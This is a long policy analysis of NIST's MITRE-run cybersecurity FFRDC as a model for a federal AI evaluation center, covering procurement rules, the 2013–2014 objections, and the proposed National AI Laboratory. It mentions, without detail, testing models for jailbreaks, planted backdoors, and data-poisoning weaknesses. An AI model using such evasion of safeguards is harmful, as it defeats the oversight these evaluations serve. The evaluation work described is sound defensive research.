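# NIST's cybersecurity research center run by MITRE as a model for an AI evaluation center

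## What the cybersecurity center is and why it comes up in debates on AI testing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It studies measurement and writes technical standards and guidelines, many of them on computer security. NIST does not regulate industry. Some of its security standards are mandatory for federal agencies, but companies adopt them by choice.

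Since 2014 NIST has paid MITRE, a nonprofit, to run the National Cybersecurity FFRDC (NCF), or the cybersecurity center. An FFRDC, or federally funded research and development center, is a body that the government funds and a private organization runs under a long-term agreement. NIST also has an office within the agency that tests advanced AI models. Some policy writers want the Commerce Department to set up an FFRDC for AI testing. The NCF is the obvious precedent because it belongs to the same department and agency and works in a related field.

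### How an FFRDC works

The US government began funding centers of this kind after the Second World War to keep scientists and engineers working on its problems without hiring them as civil servants. The California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA under this arrangement. The RAND Corporation runs several centers for the military, and the company Leidos Biomedical Research runs the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research. MITRE (2025), which operates six federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), put the total number of these centers nationwide at 42.

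The rules come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide rulebook for buying goods and services. They had been in section 35.017 since 1990, and much writing on FFRDCs still cites that number, which is out of date for NIST. In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the rulebook, rewrote it in shorter form to carry out an executive order and released the new text part by part as a model for agencies to adopt. The Department of Commerce (2025) reminded its contracting officers that the model text does not bind the department until its senior procurement executive signs it. Olivia Bradley, who held that post, signed on 19 December 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Class Deviation from the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) covers all 53 parts and stays in effect until Commerce rescinds it or the FAR incorporates it.

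The new rules on FFRDCs are in subpart 35.4 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, and they may still change. The Council formally proposed the new Part 35 in September 2026, with 30 days for comment, and the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the formal proposals go further than the text agencies have been using. Readers may also find the old version, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an unofficial reprint. The two versions differ little on basic policy. One change is that the old version said it was "not the Government's intent" that an FFRDC use its special access to compete with companies, while the new one forbids it.

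The agency that funds and oversees an FFRDC is its sponsor, and the organization that runs it is its operator. An operator may be a university or group of universities, a nonprofit or an industrial firm. An operator with other business must run the FFRDC as an identifiably separate unit. The FAR does not specify who owns the buildings and equipment, but the sponsor and operator must define in their agreement who would own the capital assets if their relationship ended.

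An FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term need that existing government or contractor resources cannot meet as effectively. For that purpose, unlike an ordinary contractor, it can see government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary material, and use government employees, facilities and equipment.

That access explains the ban on competing with companies. A contractor that had read its rivals' confidential files would have an unfair advantage in bidding against them, and the rivals would have good reason to stop sharing. So the sponsoring agreement (the written agreement that sets the center's purpose and rules) must bar an FFRDC from competing with other organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. The center may work for agencies other than its sponsor, but only when the private sector does not offer the work. The ban does not cover a parent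 organization's other units, so the NCF cannot bid against a cybersecurity company, but MITRE can through any business it has outside its FFRDCs.

The center must also operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, be free of organizational conflicts of interest (other business or ties that could bias its work), and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. MITRE describes FFRDCs as "funded by the government but not controlled by it", but the FAR defines the sponsor as the agency that manages, administers, monitors and funds the center and is responsible for its overall use. Independence here seems to mean independent technical judgment, not freedom for the center to choose its own work. How much control NIST has over MITRE in practice depends on their contract.

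MITRE also writes that the FAR requires FFRDCs to give their sponsors a specialized, agile workforce that would be hard to assemble from federal employees. The rules are weaker than that: they encourage long relationships because continuity attracts good people, and they list quick response as one thing such a relationship should help the center provide. Whether an FFRDC hires better than an agency is an empirical question.

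A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor may renew it. The agreement must state the center's purpose, how the two sides would close the center, what happens to retained earnings, and whether the center may take outside work. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the job, and how well and how economically the center has done it. The head of the agency must then approve the decision. If the sponsor withdraws, it must phase out the center unless another agency takes it over.

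Setting up a new federally funded research and development center takes at least a few months. Unless a law requires the center, the sponsor must publish a notice and ask for comments at least 90 days before issuing the contract. It must also notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and get the agency head's approval. The military departments, Homeland Security and NASA must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending defense appropriations on a newer center. That rule does not list the Commerce Department.

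Other conditions would affect an AI center more directly. The sponsor must verify that existing alternatives cannot effectively meet the need. For AI testing, those alternatives would presumably include NIST's own AI office as well as private evaluators. The sponsor must also make sure that the government has enough expertise to judge the center's work, so an AI FFRDC could not replace government experts altogether.

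### The NCCoE, the NCF and MITRE

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is a NIST program that is easy to mistake for the FFRDC, partly because their names are similar. NIST founded the NCCoE in 2012 with the state of Maryland and Montgomery County, and its labs are in Rockville, Maryland. Representatives of an industry bring it a security problem that many firms in their sector share, such as how to protect health records on mobile devices. The NCCoE forms a team from technology companies, other agencies and universities, and the team builds a working example from products already on the market. NIST then publishes a practice guide with the materials and information others need to build the same thing.

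The National Cybersecurity FFRDC (NCF), a federally funded research and development center, supports the work of NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). NIST awarded MITRE the contract to run the NCF in September 2014, about two and a half years after the NCCoE opened. It was the Commerce Department's first FFRDC. The first orders under the contract covered operations management and facilities planning as well as technical projects, so MITRE's role went beyond research from the start.

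MITRE operates the cybersecurity center and five other FFRDCs, which serve the Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration, the Treasury and Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Department of Health and Human Services. The Commerce Department, which sponsors the cybersecurity center through NIST, also co-sponsors the Treasury center.

In AI, copying "the NCCoE model" can mean adopting either a program in which companies and a federal agency build demonstrations together or an arrangement in which a nonprofit supplies much of the labor. NIST ran the program for more than two years without the FFRDC, and Commerce could in principle adopt either for AI without the other.

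### NIST's AI testing office

The office that tests AI models for NIST began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described this as a sharp departure from the Biden-era approach, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the office's primary role looked more or less the same. FedScoop seems closer to right about what the staff would do, since the office went on evaluating models, writing security guidance and making voluntary agreements with companies.

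The current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reported that the order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* quotes the stated reason, that the technology does "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

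The office most likely changed its name in the days or weeks after the order, though NIST's page on the office gives no date. NIST edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, on 30 September, the day after the order was signed. In NIST's list of news items, the notices from earlier in 2026 use "CAISI", and only the newest uses the new name.

The new name can mislead, because AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. The order uses the term for anything that meets the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, which roughly covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* called the change "linguistic rather than architectural". But the order also asks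 the president's science adviser to propose a new federal definition within 60 days, so the legal meaning could change.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses American and foreign systems, the spread of foreign ones, and possible backdoors in adversaries' models. It also helps write security guidelines and voluntary standards, develops evaluation methods with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and represents the United States abroad against foreign regulation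 that NIST considers burdensome.

The remit does not give CAISSI the power to demand a model, so its access to models depends on what developers agree to. The remit also does not specify who should carry out the tests. Representing the country abroad is clearly a job for officials, but a contractor's staff could run evaluations under CAISSI's direction without NIST having to change the remit.

### Why the cybersecurity center enters the debate

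The NCCoE and CAISI both work through voluntary cooperation with companies, and both use cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which are contracts for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside party. Technology companies join NCCoE projects under CRADAs, and CAISI signed one with the nonprofit OpenMined.

NIST has also made an award to MITRE for AI work, funding "AI Economic Security Centers", one of them devoted to manufacturing productivity. Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, said the agreement would focus on helping US companies make high-value products more efficiently and bring new technologies to market. MITRE plans to use its AI lab in the centers, along with its public tools, including ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of hacking techniques. The centers are evidence that NIST is comfortable with MITRE as a partner in AI, but they are weak evidence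 about testing, since their announced purpose is to get AI into use.

Demand for outside checks on AI developers has grown. On the day of the renaming order, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that, under the accord, developers are expected to keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent external assessments and have board committees receive the results. The companies choose and hire their own assessors, so the accord does not settle how much testing the government should be able to do for itself, or through whom.

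Some writers argue that Commerce should build an AI evaluation center the way NIST built the NCF. A paper from the Federation of American Scientists, for example, proposes a National AI Laboratory (NAIL), an FFRDC under Commerce. Others would keep the testing with government staff and strengthen the existing office. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged lawmakers to make sure that CAISI had enough resources and authority. The two sides disagree about how much control NIST has over MITRE, what the cybersecurity center has delivered, whether its way of working suits tests of unreleased models, and whether a contractor could more easily hire specialists and secure funding.

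## Why NIST chose a contractor-run center for cybersecurity, and who objected

By April 2013, 14 months after it opened, the NCCoE had formal partnerships with 11 technology companies, including Cisco, Intel, McAfee and Symantec. The companies had pledged hardware, software and staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST looks to fund cybersecurity R&D center* (2013). Cybersecurity was also becoming a larger part of NIST's work. That February, President Obama had directed the agency to write a framework to help government and companies protect their networks (Nextgov, *NIST cybersecurity center moves into high gear*, 2013). On 22 April, a week after announcing the partnerships, NIST announced that it wanted to sponsor an FFRDC.

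### What NIST wanted from an FFRDC

NIST published the plan in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. In *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2013), it listed three kinds of work for the operator. The operator's engineers would help build the NCCoE's demonstration systems, bring in private companies and plan how to get the results into use. The operator would also help manage projects, and it would run the building, including custodial work, physical access and maintenance.

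NIST gave its reasons in a press release the same day. It said an FFRDC could quickly assemble scientists and engineers, could see government and supplier data that ordinary contractors cannot, and, as a nonprofit, would not favor any company or product. Patrick Gallagher, then NIST's director, said the approach would let the NCCoE be "as nimble as possible". Federal staff would still manage the center overall.

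NIST did not explain why it could not hire more federal staff instead. It did not compare the center with a larger federal workforce, or mention pay or hiring rules, in the notices or the release. It later wrote of an "urgent national requirement" to assemble talent rapidly, which implies that it doubted it could recruit fast enough by itself, but it gave no figures. The 2013 documents are therefore weak evidence that an AI center should be an FFRDC because agencies hire too slowly.

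### The legal test

The conditions for creating an FFRDC have changed little since then. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Establishing or changing an FFRDC* (2011) required that the government give public notice, have no effective alternative and have enough expertise to judge the work. SamSearch's *FAR 35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, a plain-language summary, also lists cost controls, a mission clear enough to separate the center's work from other work, and reasonable continuity of support.

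NIST met the publication requirement with three notices, on 22 April, 21 June and 16 July 2013. All three had the same comment deadline, 22 July, so anyone who learned of the plan from the July notice had six days to respond. The scope of work stayed the same. In June NIST added a promise to summarize and address every comment in public.

NIST had a good case on expertise, though it did not argue the point separately. It writes the government's computer security standards, its employees were already running the NCCoE, and it planned to set the FFRDC's research and engineering agenda itself.

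For continuity, NIST planned a contract with a five-year base period and four five-year options, which would allow it to extend the contract but not oblige it to. According to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, NIST moved the last date for placing orders from 2019 to 2029, and MITRE (2024) announced the latest five-year renewal that October. These extensions are good evidence that the relationship has lasted, but they do not show how steady the funding was from year to year.

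The condition on alternative sources was the one that critics attacked. In all three notices of 2013, NIST claimed that no existing FFRDC or "contract vehicles" provided the scope of services it required. (A contract vehicle is an existing contract that an agency can order from.)

### Who objected

NIST heard from 46 commenters and analyzed their comments in *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center*, published on 10 January 2014. Three comments opposed the FFRDC and two opposed government spending in general. NIST also counted 73 other comments and questions from 43 commenters, mostly about the planned contract. Those 43 did not necessarily support the plan, since organizations thinking of bidding on a contract would be expected to ask questions about it.

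NIST did not name the opponents, but one of them was almost certainly the Professional Services Council, a trade association of companies that sell services to the government. Smart Contracting (2013), a blog on federal procurement, summarized the comments the council submitted on 9 May 2013. The council argued that NIST had defined the work too loosely and risked creating an open-ended organization that would receive work without competition. It asked NIST to drop the plan.

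The council's members had an obvious interest in opposing the plan, since they cannot bid for work that goes to an FFRDC. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the 40 FFRDCs then operating had spent $17.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2011. The Professional Services Council's *PSC Questions Scope of DHS FFRDC* (2015) objected to a Homeland Security center on similar grounds. Even so, the council's arguments against NIST's plan deserve an answer on the merits, and NIST answered some of them much better than others.

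### The objections and NIST's replies

Two commenters wrote that hundreds of private firms could do the work. NIST agreed that the private sector had the skills, but replied that firms "motivated by profit and future competitive opportunities" would be less objective than an organization managing an FFRDC, and that the NCCoE relied on engineers from many organizations working side by side.

This is a reasonable answer for the technical projects, in which the operator works with products from competing companies, but a poor one for running the building. A company that cleans the labs or controls the doors needs no special objectivity, and NIST gave no reason for putting those jobs in an FFRDC. In the award notice, NIST (2014) capped the first three orders at about $29 million in total, including $17.6 million for operations management and facilities planning. That order ran for five years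 and the two technical orders for two, so the totals overstate support work's share, but it was clearly a large part of the plan.

NIST also relied on FFRDCs being nonprofits, as it had described them in April 2013, but the law did not require this. By December it correctly stated that an industrial firm could operate one, and it then held an open competition that such a firm could have won. If one had won, NIST would have had to rely on conflict-of-interest rules, rather than the absence of a profit motive, to keep the operator neutral. The ban on competing for federal contracts would not have bound the rest of the firm.

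Two commenters argued that the government could handle conflicts of interest through ordinary means, such as contract terms or requiring a firm to sell the business that causes the conflict. NIST replied that the operator might see the intellectual property of many competing companies, and that an FFRDC would prevent conflicts from arising. This was NIST's strongest reply. McAfee and Symantec, for example, sold rival antivirus products and were both NCCoE partners. Selling a business removes one known conflict, but the NCCoE kept adding industries and partners, so a firm with many commercial ties would have kept running into new conflicts. NIST did not make this point about new conflicts explicitly or explain why confidentiality terms would fail. An AI center would have a similar problem if rival developers gave it their unreleased models.

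One commenter said NIST had not shown that existing contracts and FFRDCs were inadequate. NIST replied that it had reviewed the 40 existing FFRDCs and found only one with cybersecurity in its mission and vision statement, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. NIST rejected the institute because the institute's mission and staff focus were much narrower than the NCCoE's work of getting industry to adopt security solutions built from commercial products.

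Searching mission statements is a crude way to look for capable organizations. According to NIST, MITRE already operated six other FFRDCs when it won the contract, so it was already doing this kind of work for other agencies. NIST could have defended its method by noting that an FFRDC must stay within the purpose its sponsor sets. An aviation center, for example, cannot take on the security of health records just because its parent organization has the right people. But that defense doesn't apply to ordinary contractors, for which NIST cited market research and reported only the conclusion.

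The Professional Services Council also had a legal point. The test in the regulation is whether other sources could meet the need. NIST had instead addressed whether a suitable contract was already in place, though an agency can always sign a new one. In the January 2014 notice, NIST dropped the phrase about contract vehicles from its justification and claimed that "no existing alternative sources" could effectively meet its needs, which is close to the regulation's wording. NIST did not credit the council for the change, but the objection probably prompted it.

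Another commenter suggested that a request for information or a draft request for proposals would bring in many qualified firms. NIST replied that it would publish a draft, and by then it had already published parts of one. But NIST had already decided to use an FFRDC, and the draft invited organizations to run one, so the responses could not show whether firms could do the same work under ordinary contracts.

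Two commenters complained that NIST had not clearly stated the FFRDC's basis, purpose and mission. NIST promised more detail in the draft. In the summary it published with the final request in April, NIST (2014) still described the work broadly, as support for the NCCoE's projects plus research and engineering on trustworthy information systems for the US government. Individual orders set narrower limits. The first two covered "use cases", which address problems in a particular industry, and "building blocks", which address technical problems shared by several industries.

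The last objection was that a new FFRDC would expose NIST to high costs and criticism from Congress. NIST answered that it would hold a competition for the main contract and negotiate the cost and terms of each order before work began. But it confirmed the council's complaint that later orders would go to the operator without further competition. Negotiating with a single supplier is a weaker check on price than competition, and it works only if the agency's staff can judge what the work should cost. NIST also raised the contract's ceiling from the $2 billion over 25 years that NIST (2014) anticipated in February to $5 billion in April, without giving a reason in the April notice. The ceiling didn't commit NIST to spending that much, but raising it did little to answer critics who were worried about open-ended growth.

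### What changed before the award

Despite the objections, NIST kept its basic plan, including the FFRDC, the single contract and the facilities work. It mostly changed the wording. It rewrote its legal justification and replaced a line allowing "non-sponsors" to use the center with one that limited outside use to other federal agencies. By the time of the award, it was also calling the second area of work "operations management" instead of program and project management. NIST did not attribute either of the last two changes to the comments.

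The process took much longer than NIST had planned. In the first notice, NIST expected to request proposals in the summer of 2013, but it did not do so until 2 April 2014. In between, it answered the comments, published the partial draft in late December and held an industry day on 8 January, where officials explained the NCCoE and the planned orders and then took written questions from participants (NIST 2014). By 19 February it had also responded to the comments on the draft (NIST 2014). Proposals were due on 29 May, and NIST awarded the contract to MITRE on 19 September 2014, about 17 months after the first notice.

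The legally required notice period took only about three of those months. The rest went to answering comments, preparing the request and choosing an operator. Commerce might move faster with an AI center because it has done this once, but setting one up would probably still take more than a few months from the announcement.

### Which predictions can be checked today

One of the promises NIST made in 2013 and 2014 was that federal staff would stay in charge of the NCCoE. Selinger (2014) quoted a NIST spokeswoman who said that a core group of NIST employees would continue to staff the center, "augmented" by the operator's experts. MITRE expected the FFRDC to employ 40 security professionals. Donna Dodson, who directed the NCCoE, later told CyberScoop that NIST provided the technical leadership and direction while MITRE provided the personnel. Her description fits the promise, but it suggests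 that MITRE supplied more of the labor than the spokeswoman had implied.

Staffing records and the dates of the first practice guides can show whether the FFRDC assembled people quickly. It is harder to check whether the FFRDC sped up the adoption of better security, which was the purpose of the plan. That would take evidence that companies used the guides, not just a count of publications.

Neutrality is also hard to measure. Dodson mentioned 26 partner companies, up from the 11 that had joined before the FFRDC existed. The increase is consistent with companies trusting MITRE, but NIST might have attracted as many by running more projects with its own staff.

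The Professional Services Council's warning that the FFRDC would become an open-ended organization can be checked against spending under the contract and the share of orders from other agencies. The council's main claim, that private firms could have done the work just as well, is much harder to test, because NIST never tried the same work under competed contracts. The closest comparison is with the NCCoE's first two and a half years, when the program was new and much smaller.

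## The case for a contractor-run AI evaluation center

Supporters of a contractor-run center think that the Commerce Department has taken on more AI work than its own staff can handle, and that an FFRDC could bring in specialists faster and in larger numbers. Commerce could sponsor a new center for AI, which would mean repeating the process NIST went through in 2013 and 2014. It could also give MITRE more AI work under MITRE's existing contract, as NIST began doing in 2025.

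### The proposal for a National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* sets out a detailed proposal for Commerce to sponsor an FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory (NAIL), within two years. By the paper's count, nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan involve Commerce. The paper argues that "no existing federal institution combines the flexibility, scale, and technical depth" to support that work fully. Its main reason for using a contractor is that federal hiring rules and pay caps make it hard for Commerce to recruit.

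NAIL would have four functions:

- Advancing the science of AI. Researchers would develop ways to measure and compare models, including tests that predict how well a model will do on real tasks.
- Leading on international standards. Those measurements would feed into AI standards that other countries might adopt, which would help American companies sell AI abroad.
- Finding and reducing security risks. Staff would look for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), backdoors (hidden behavior that someone has planted), leaks of sensitive data and weaknesses to tampering with training data. They would also check whether attackers could get dangerous biological information out of a model.
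- Supporting export controls. The laboratory would help Commerce decide whether a model or a piece of hardware is capable enough to need restrictions.

Some staff would study basic questions, such as how to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. Others would regularly test new American and foreign models, help write purchasing guidelines for federal agencies and respond to urgent security problems. NAIL's supporters see the basic research partly as a way to recruit, since they expect the best researchers to want to do it.

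NAIL would therefore be much more than an evaluation center. It would also have mixed incentives, because the same laboratory would test American models and help promote them abroad, and a bad result could hurt exports. CAISSI already has a similar mix of duties, and moving the tests to a contractor would not remove the problem.

### What NAIL would cost

NAIL's supporters would keep costs down by having the laboratory test models that others have trained. Training a model at industry scale can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The supporters estimate that computing for evaluations and experiments would cost millions of dollars a year, depending on the size of the effort.

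The proposal includes a small version, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), with dozens of researchers and support staff. It might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, which the proposal describes as the scale of the cybersecurity center. A March 2025 HigherGov record supports the comparison, showing about $230 million committed under the cybersecurity center's contract since 2014, or a little over $20 million a year.

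The supporters give no budget for the full version, but compare it to the Software Engineering Institute, which has a staff of about 700 and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per employee, including everything the institute buys. An AI laboratory with 700 people would probably cost more than $130 million a year, because it would have to compete for AI researchers and pay for large amounts of computing.

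TACK's supporters admit that it could not do everything the Action Plan asks of Commerce. They present it as a way to show the value of an AI FFRDC "on an accelerated timeline". A smaller center would be quicker to staff and easier to fund, but the rules on public notice and approval do not depend on size. The cybersecurity center is about as big as TACK would be, and NIST still needed 17 months to go from the first notice to a contract.

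The proposal would also expand NIST's own AI office, then called CAISI, which would coordinate standards and policy and oversee the laboratory. A separate NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress would authorize, would raise private and philanthropic money and run fellowships. Someone could therefore support both NAIL and a stronger government testing office, though the two would probably compete for the same appropriations.

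### How NAIL would meet the legal conditions

NAIL's supporters address each condition for creating a new FFRDC. They cite the older section of the federal purchasing rules, but the basic conditions are much the same in the text Commerce now uses.

The supporters give their longest answer to the condition that existing sources cannot do the job. The Software Engineering Institute knows a great deal about building AI systems, but its mission is to serve the Defense Department. Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley, two national laboratories that are also FFRDCs, aim their main AI efforts at scientific discovery. Companies and universities do some of the relevant research, but the supporters consider it not comprehensive enough for Commerce's needs.

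This survey is more informative than NIST's 2013 search of mission statements because it covers the work itself. But it has a similar gap, with little on whether Commerce could buy evaluations under ordinary contracts. The supporters themselves mention "non-profits devoted to AI measurement" among the organizations that might run NAIL. If a nonprofit already knows enough to run a national laboratory for AI measurement, Commerce could presumably pay it to measure AI without creating an FFRDC.

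CAISI has already hired a company to develop some of its tests. According to Intelligence Community News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA*, CAISI chose Signature Science to develop benchmarks for the chemical and biological capabilities of frontier models. It used a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for later orders, with a ceiling of $3 million. The agreement is small, and a company can build a benchmark without seeing an unreleased model. But NAIL's supporters would still need to explain why CAISI could not sign more agreements like this one.

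NAIL's supporters could best reply with the argument NIST made for the cybersecurity center, that an operator with access to several rivals' secrets should not have a business that depends on them. A company that tests models for the government may also want to sell services to the developers. The supporters mention independence from commercial interests, but they spend much more of their paper on recruitment and scale. The conflict-of-interest argument seems stronger, because Congress could ease hiring rules or raise budgets without an FFRDC.

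On the other conditions, the supporters expect CAISI to supply the government expertise needed to judge the laboratory's work. They concede that steady funding may depend on continued support from Congress. They leave the choice of operator to Commerce and NIST.

They expect the process to take about 18 months from the first announcement, which they call "a significant length of time in the AI field". Their precedents are the cybersecurity center and a systems engineering center at the Department of Homeland Security, which announced its plan in April 2008 and chose MITRE as the operator in 2009. Neither case shows that Commerce could go faster with AI, and frontier models change a great deal in 18 months.

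### Why NAIL's supporters would not use the existing center

The cybersecurity center already belongs to NIST, so Commerce would need a reason not to give it the AI evaluation work. NAIL's supporters say the center "focuses on security needs, not on general model evaluation", and add that Commerce would have to draw a clear line between the two centers.

Their reason holds for much of what NAIL would do. A cybersecurity center has no obvious reason to measure how reliable a medical chatbot is or to advise on export controls for chips. The reason is weaker for security testing, which is one of NAIL's four functions and the main part of CAISSI's evaluation work. Whether a model can break into computer networks is a cybersecurity question, and MITRE's engineers may be as well placed to study it as the staff of a new laboratory. If Commerce created NAIL, it would have to divide security testing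 between the two centers.

### The comparison with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

NAIL's supporters rely heavily on the record of older laboratories as evidence that the arrangement works. Their main example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which has landed several rovers on Mars. By their account, NASA sets strategic goals, and the laboratory competes for missions or proposes its own. In 2011 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that NASA begin a mission to return samples from Mars. NASA decided to send a new rover and assigned the laboratory to build and operate it.

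This is good evidence that a contractor-run laboratory can handle very hard engineering for an agency over many years, but weaker evidence that the agency could not have done the work itself. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which the agency runs directly, managed the development of the James Webb Space Telescope. NAIL's supporters conclude that FFRDCs are "uniquely suited" to some problems, but the paper does not make the comparison with similar government laboratories needed to support that conclusion.

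The sponsor of an AI evaluation center would also need more expertise of its own to judge the work than the sponsor of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory does. Anyone can see whether a rover lands and drives, but a finding that a model has no dangerous capability looks the same whether the model is safe or the tests were poor. The center would depend on private companies to volunteer the models it tests unless Congress changed the law, a problem the laboratory does not have with the objects it studies.

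The supporters also cite a paper by the Institute for Defense Analyses, in which a panel of experts concluded that the best sponsors set "the what" and let the laboratory work out "the how". They would apply this to NAIL, with the laboratory and CAISI frequently exchanging information and even staff. The panel's view is informed opinion about laboratories that mostly do long-term research, and it may not suit national security tests, where the government might want to specify the method in detail so that it can compare results across models.

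NAIL's supporters acknowledge problems with contractor-run centers but propose few safeguards against them. The Department of Energy increased oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and critics then complained of micromanagement. Agencies have also been criticized for renewing FFRDC contracts without properly assessing the alternatives, and for letting centers drift beyond their original missions.

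Their argument about recruitment also mixes evidence with analogy. They report that many leading industry researchers have been looking for university posts, despite drastically lower salaries, because they want more research freedom. If so, some researchers will accept less money to choose their topics and publish. But the evidence comes from universities. A laboratory that tests unreleased models would have to keep many of its findings confidential, which the researchers who value publication most might not want.

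### Other proposals

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow's memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends an enlarged office inside NIST, called CAISI+, rather than an FFRDC. The office would have 80 to 150 technical staff, whom the government would recruit with special hiring authorities and better pay, and an operating budget of $67 million to $155 million a year. The memo and the NAIL paper, which has the same publisher, agree that Commerce lacks capacity but disagree about who should employ the staff.

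Even CAISI+ would rely on contractor-run institutions for some of its computing. Under the memo's plan, it would at first borrow classified computing from the Department of Energy's laboratories, some of which, such as Los Alamos, are FFRDCs. It would later run less sensitive tests on the laboratories' machines. Government staff would run the evaluations on computers hosted by contractors.

The memo also puts CAISI's funding in mid-2025 at $10 million a year. A full NAIL with the Software Engineering Institute's budget would have had 13 times the funding of CAISI, the office that was supposed to judge its work. Oversight would still be possible, since reviewing work takes fewer people than doing it, but an expanded CAISI is close to a precondition for NAIL.

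In a post that ExecutiveBiz reported in 2026, MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, argued for linking and adapting existing institutions instead of building new ones. He was writing about American science and technology in general. He sees a place for temporary teams that solve one technical problem and then close. FFRDCs, because they are permanent, would connect those projects to the government's long-term needs, test new capabilities under realistic conditions and supply independent evidence for decisions about adoption.

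Peters has a stake in this argument, since MITRE runs six FFRDCs. The argument still has some force for AI, because a new center needs an operator, a contract, offices and staff before it can test anything, and the cybersecurity center has had all of these for years.

### MITRE's two AI centers

NIST has recently used this approach for AI. On 22 December 2025 it announced a $20 million investment in two AI centers, and MITRE (2025) confirmed that it would operate both. One of these "AI Economic Security Centers" works on the productivity of American manufacturers, and the other on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, from cyberattacks. Both are meant to develop AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and get industry to use them.

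MITRE expects the infrastructure center to detect attacks in real time, automate the response, predict failures and search large amounts of data for new risks. It plans to use its Federal AI Sandbox, a computing facility for government AI work, and two public tools: ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, and CALDERA, software that imitates hackers. A NIST spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency would concentrate on areas where joint development and pilot testing could significantly affect adoption.

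Brian Abe, who manages MITRE's national cybersecurity division, said in CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* that MITRE would bring "all of MITRE to bear" on the work. An operator with several centers has this advantage if its staff can move between them. Most people CyberScoop asked for reactions supported more cooperation between government and industry. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that such centers often leave out the people who run power grids and water systems.

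Neither announcement named the contract. Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, called the arrangement a "new agreement", but contract data indicate that NIST used the cybersecurity center's existing contract. HigherGov (2025) lists a one-year order for AI manufacturing productivity, worth up to $9.895 million, that began on 30 September 2025, and another for the infrastructure center, worth up to $9.885 million, that began on 30 October. Both orders are under the contract number in NIST's 2014 award notice. The records don't refer to the December announcement, but the names match and the two orders add up to $19.78 million, so these orders are almost certainly the award it described.

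The orders began within about three months of the AI Action Plan, which NIST cited as a reason for the centers. NIST may have started planning earlier, but placing an order under an existing contract was still much faster than setting up a new center. The orders' value is similar to TACK's proposed annual budget and about twice CAISI's funding in mid-2025. NIST could therefore buy roughly as much AI work in a year as TACK's budget would cover without a new FFRDC, though for a different purpose.

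The manufacturing order also weakens the argument that the cybersecurity center's mission is too narrow for AI. The order is titled "AI manufacturing productivity cybersecurity support services", yet NIST publicly describes the manufacturing center's work as making high-value products more efficiently. If the contract can cover that, it could probably cover testing AI models. This flexibility is convenient for NIST, but it is also the mission drift that NAIL's supporters warn about, and it is close to what the Professional Services Council predicted in 2013. NIST negotiated the orders with MITRE without holding another competition.

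### The plans for 2026 and after

On 4 August 2026 NIST announced an agreement with the Department of Energy's Office of Science. It commits NIST to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. NIST will carry out two efforts under the agreement, both through centers that MITRE operates. The manufacturing center has launched a project that aims to use AI to increase production capacity for civilian and military drones tenfold in two years. The infrastructure center will develop agents that detect cyberattacks and repair the damage at very high speed.

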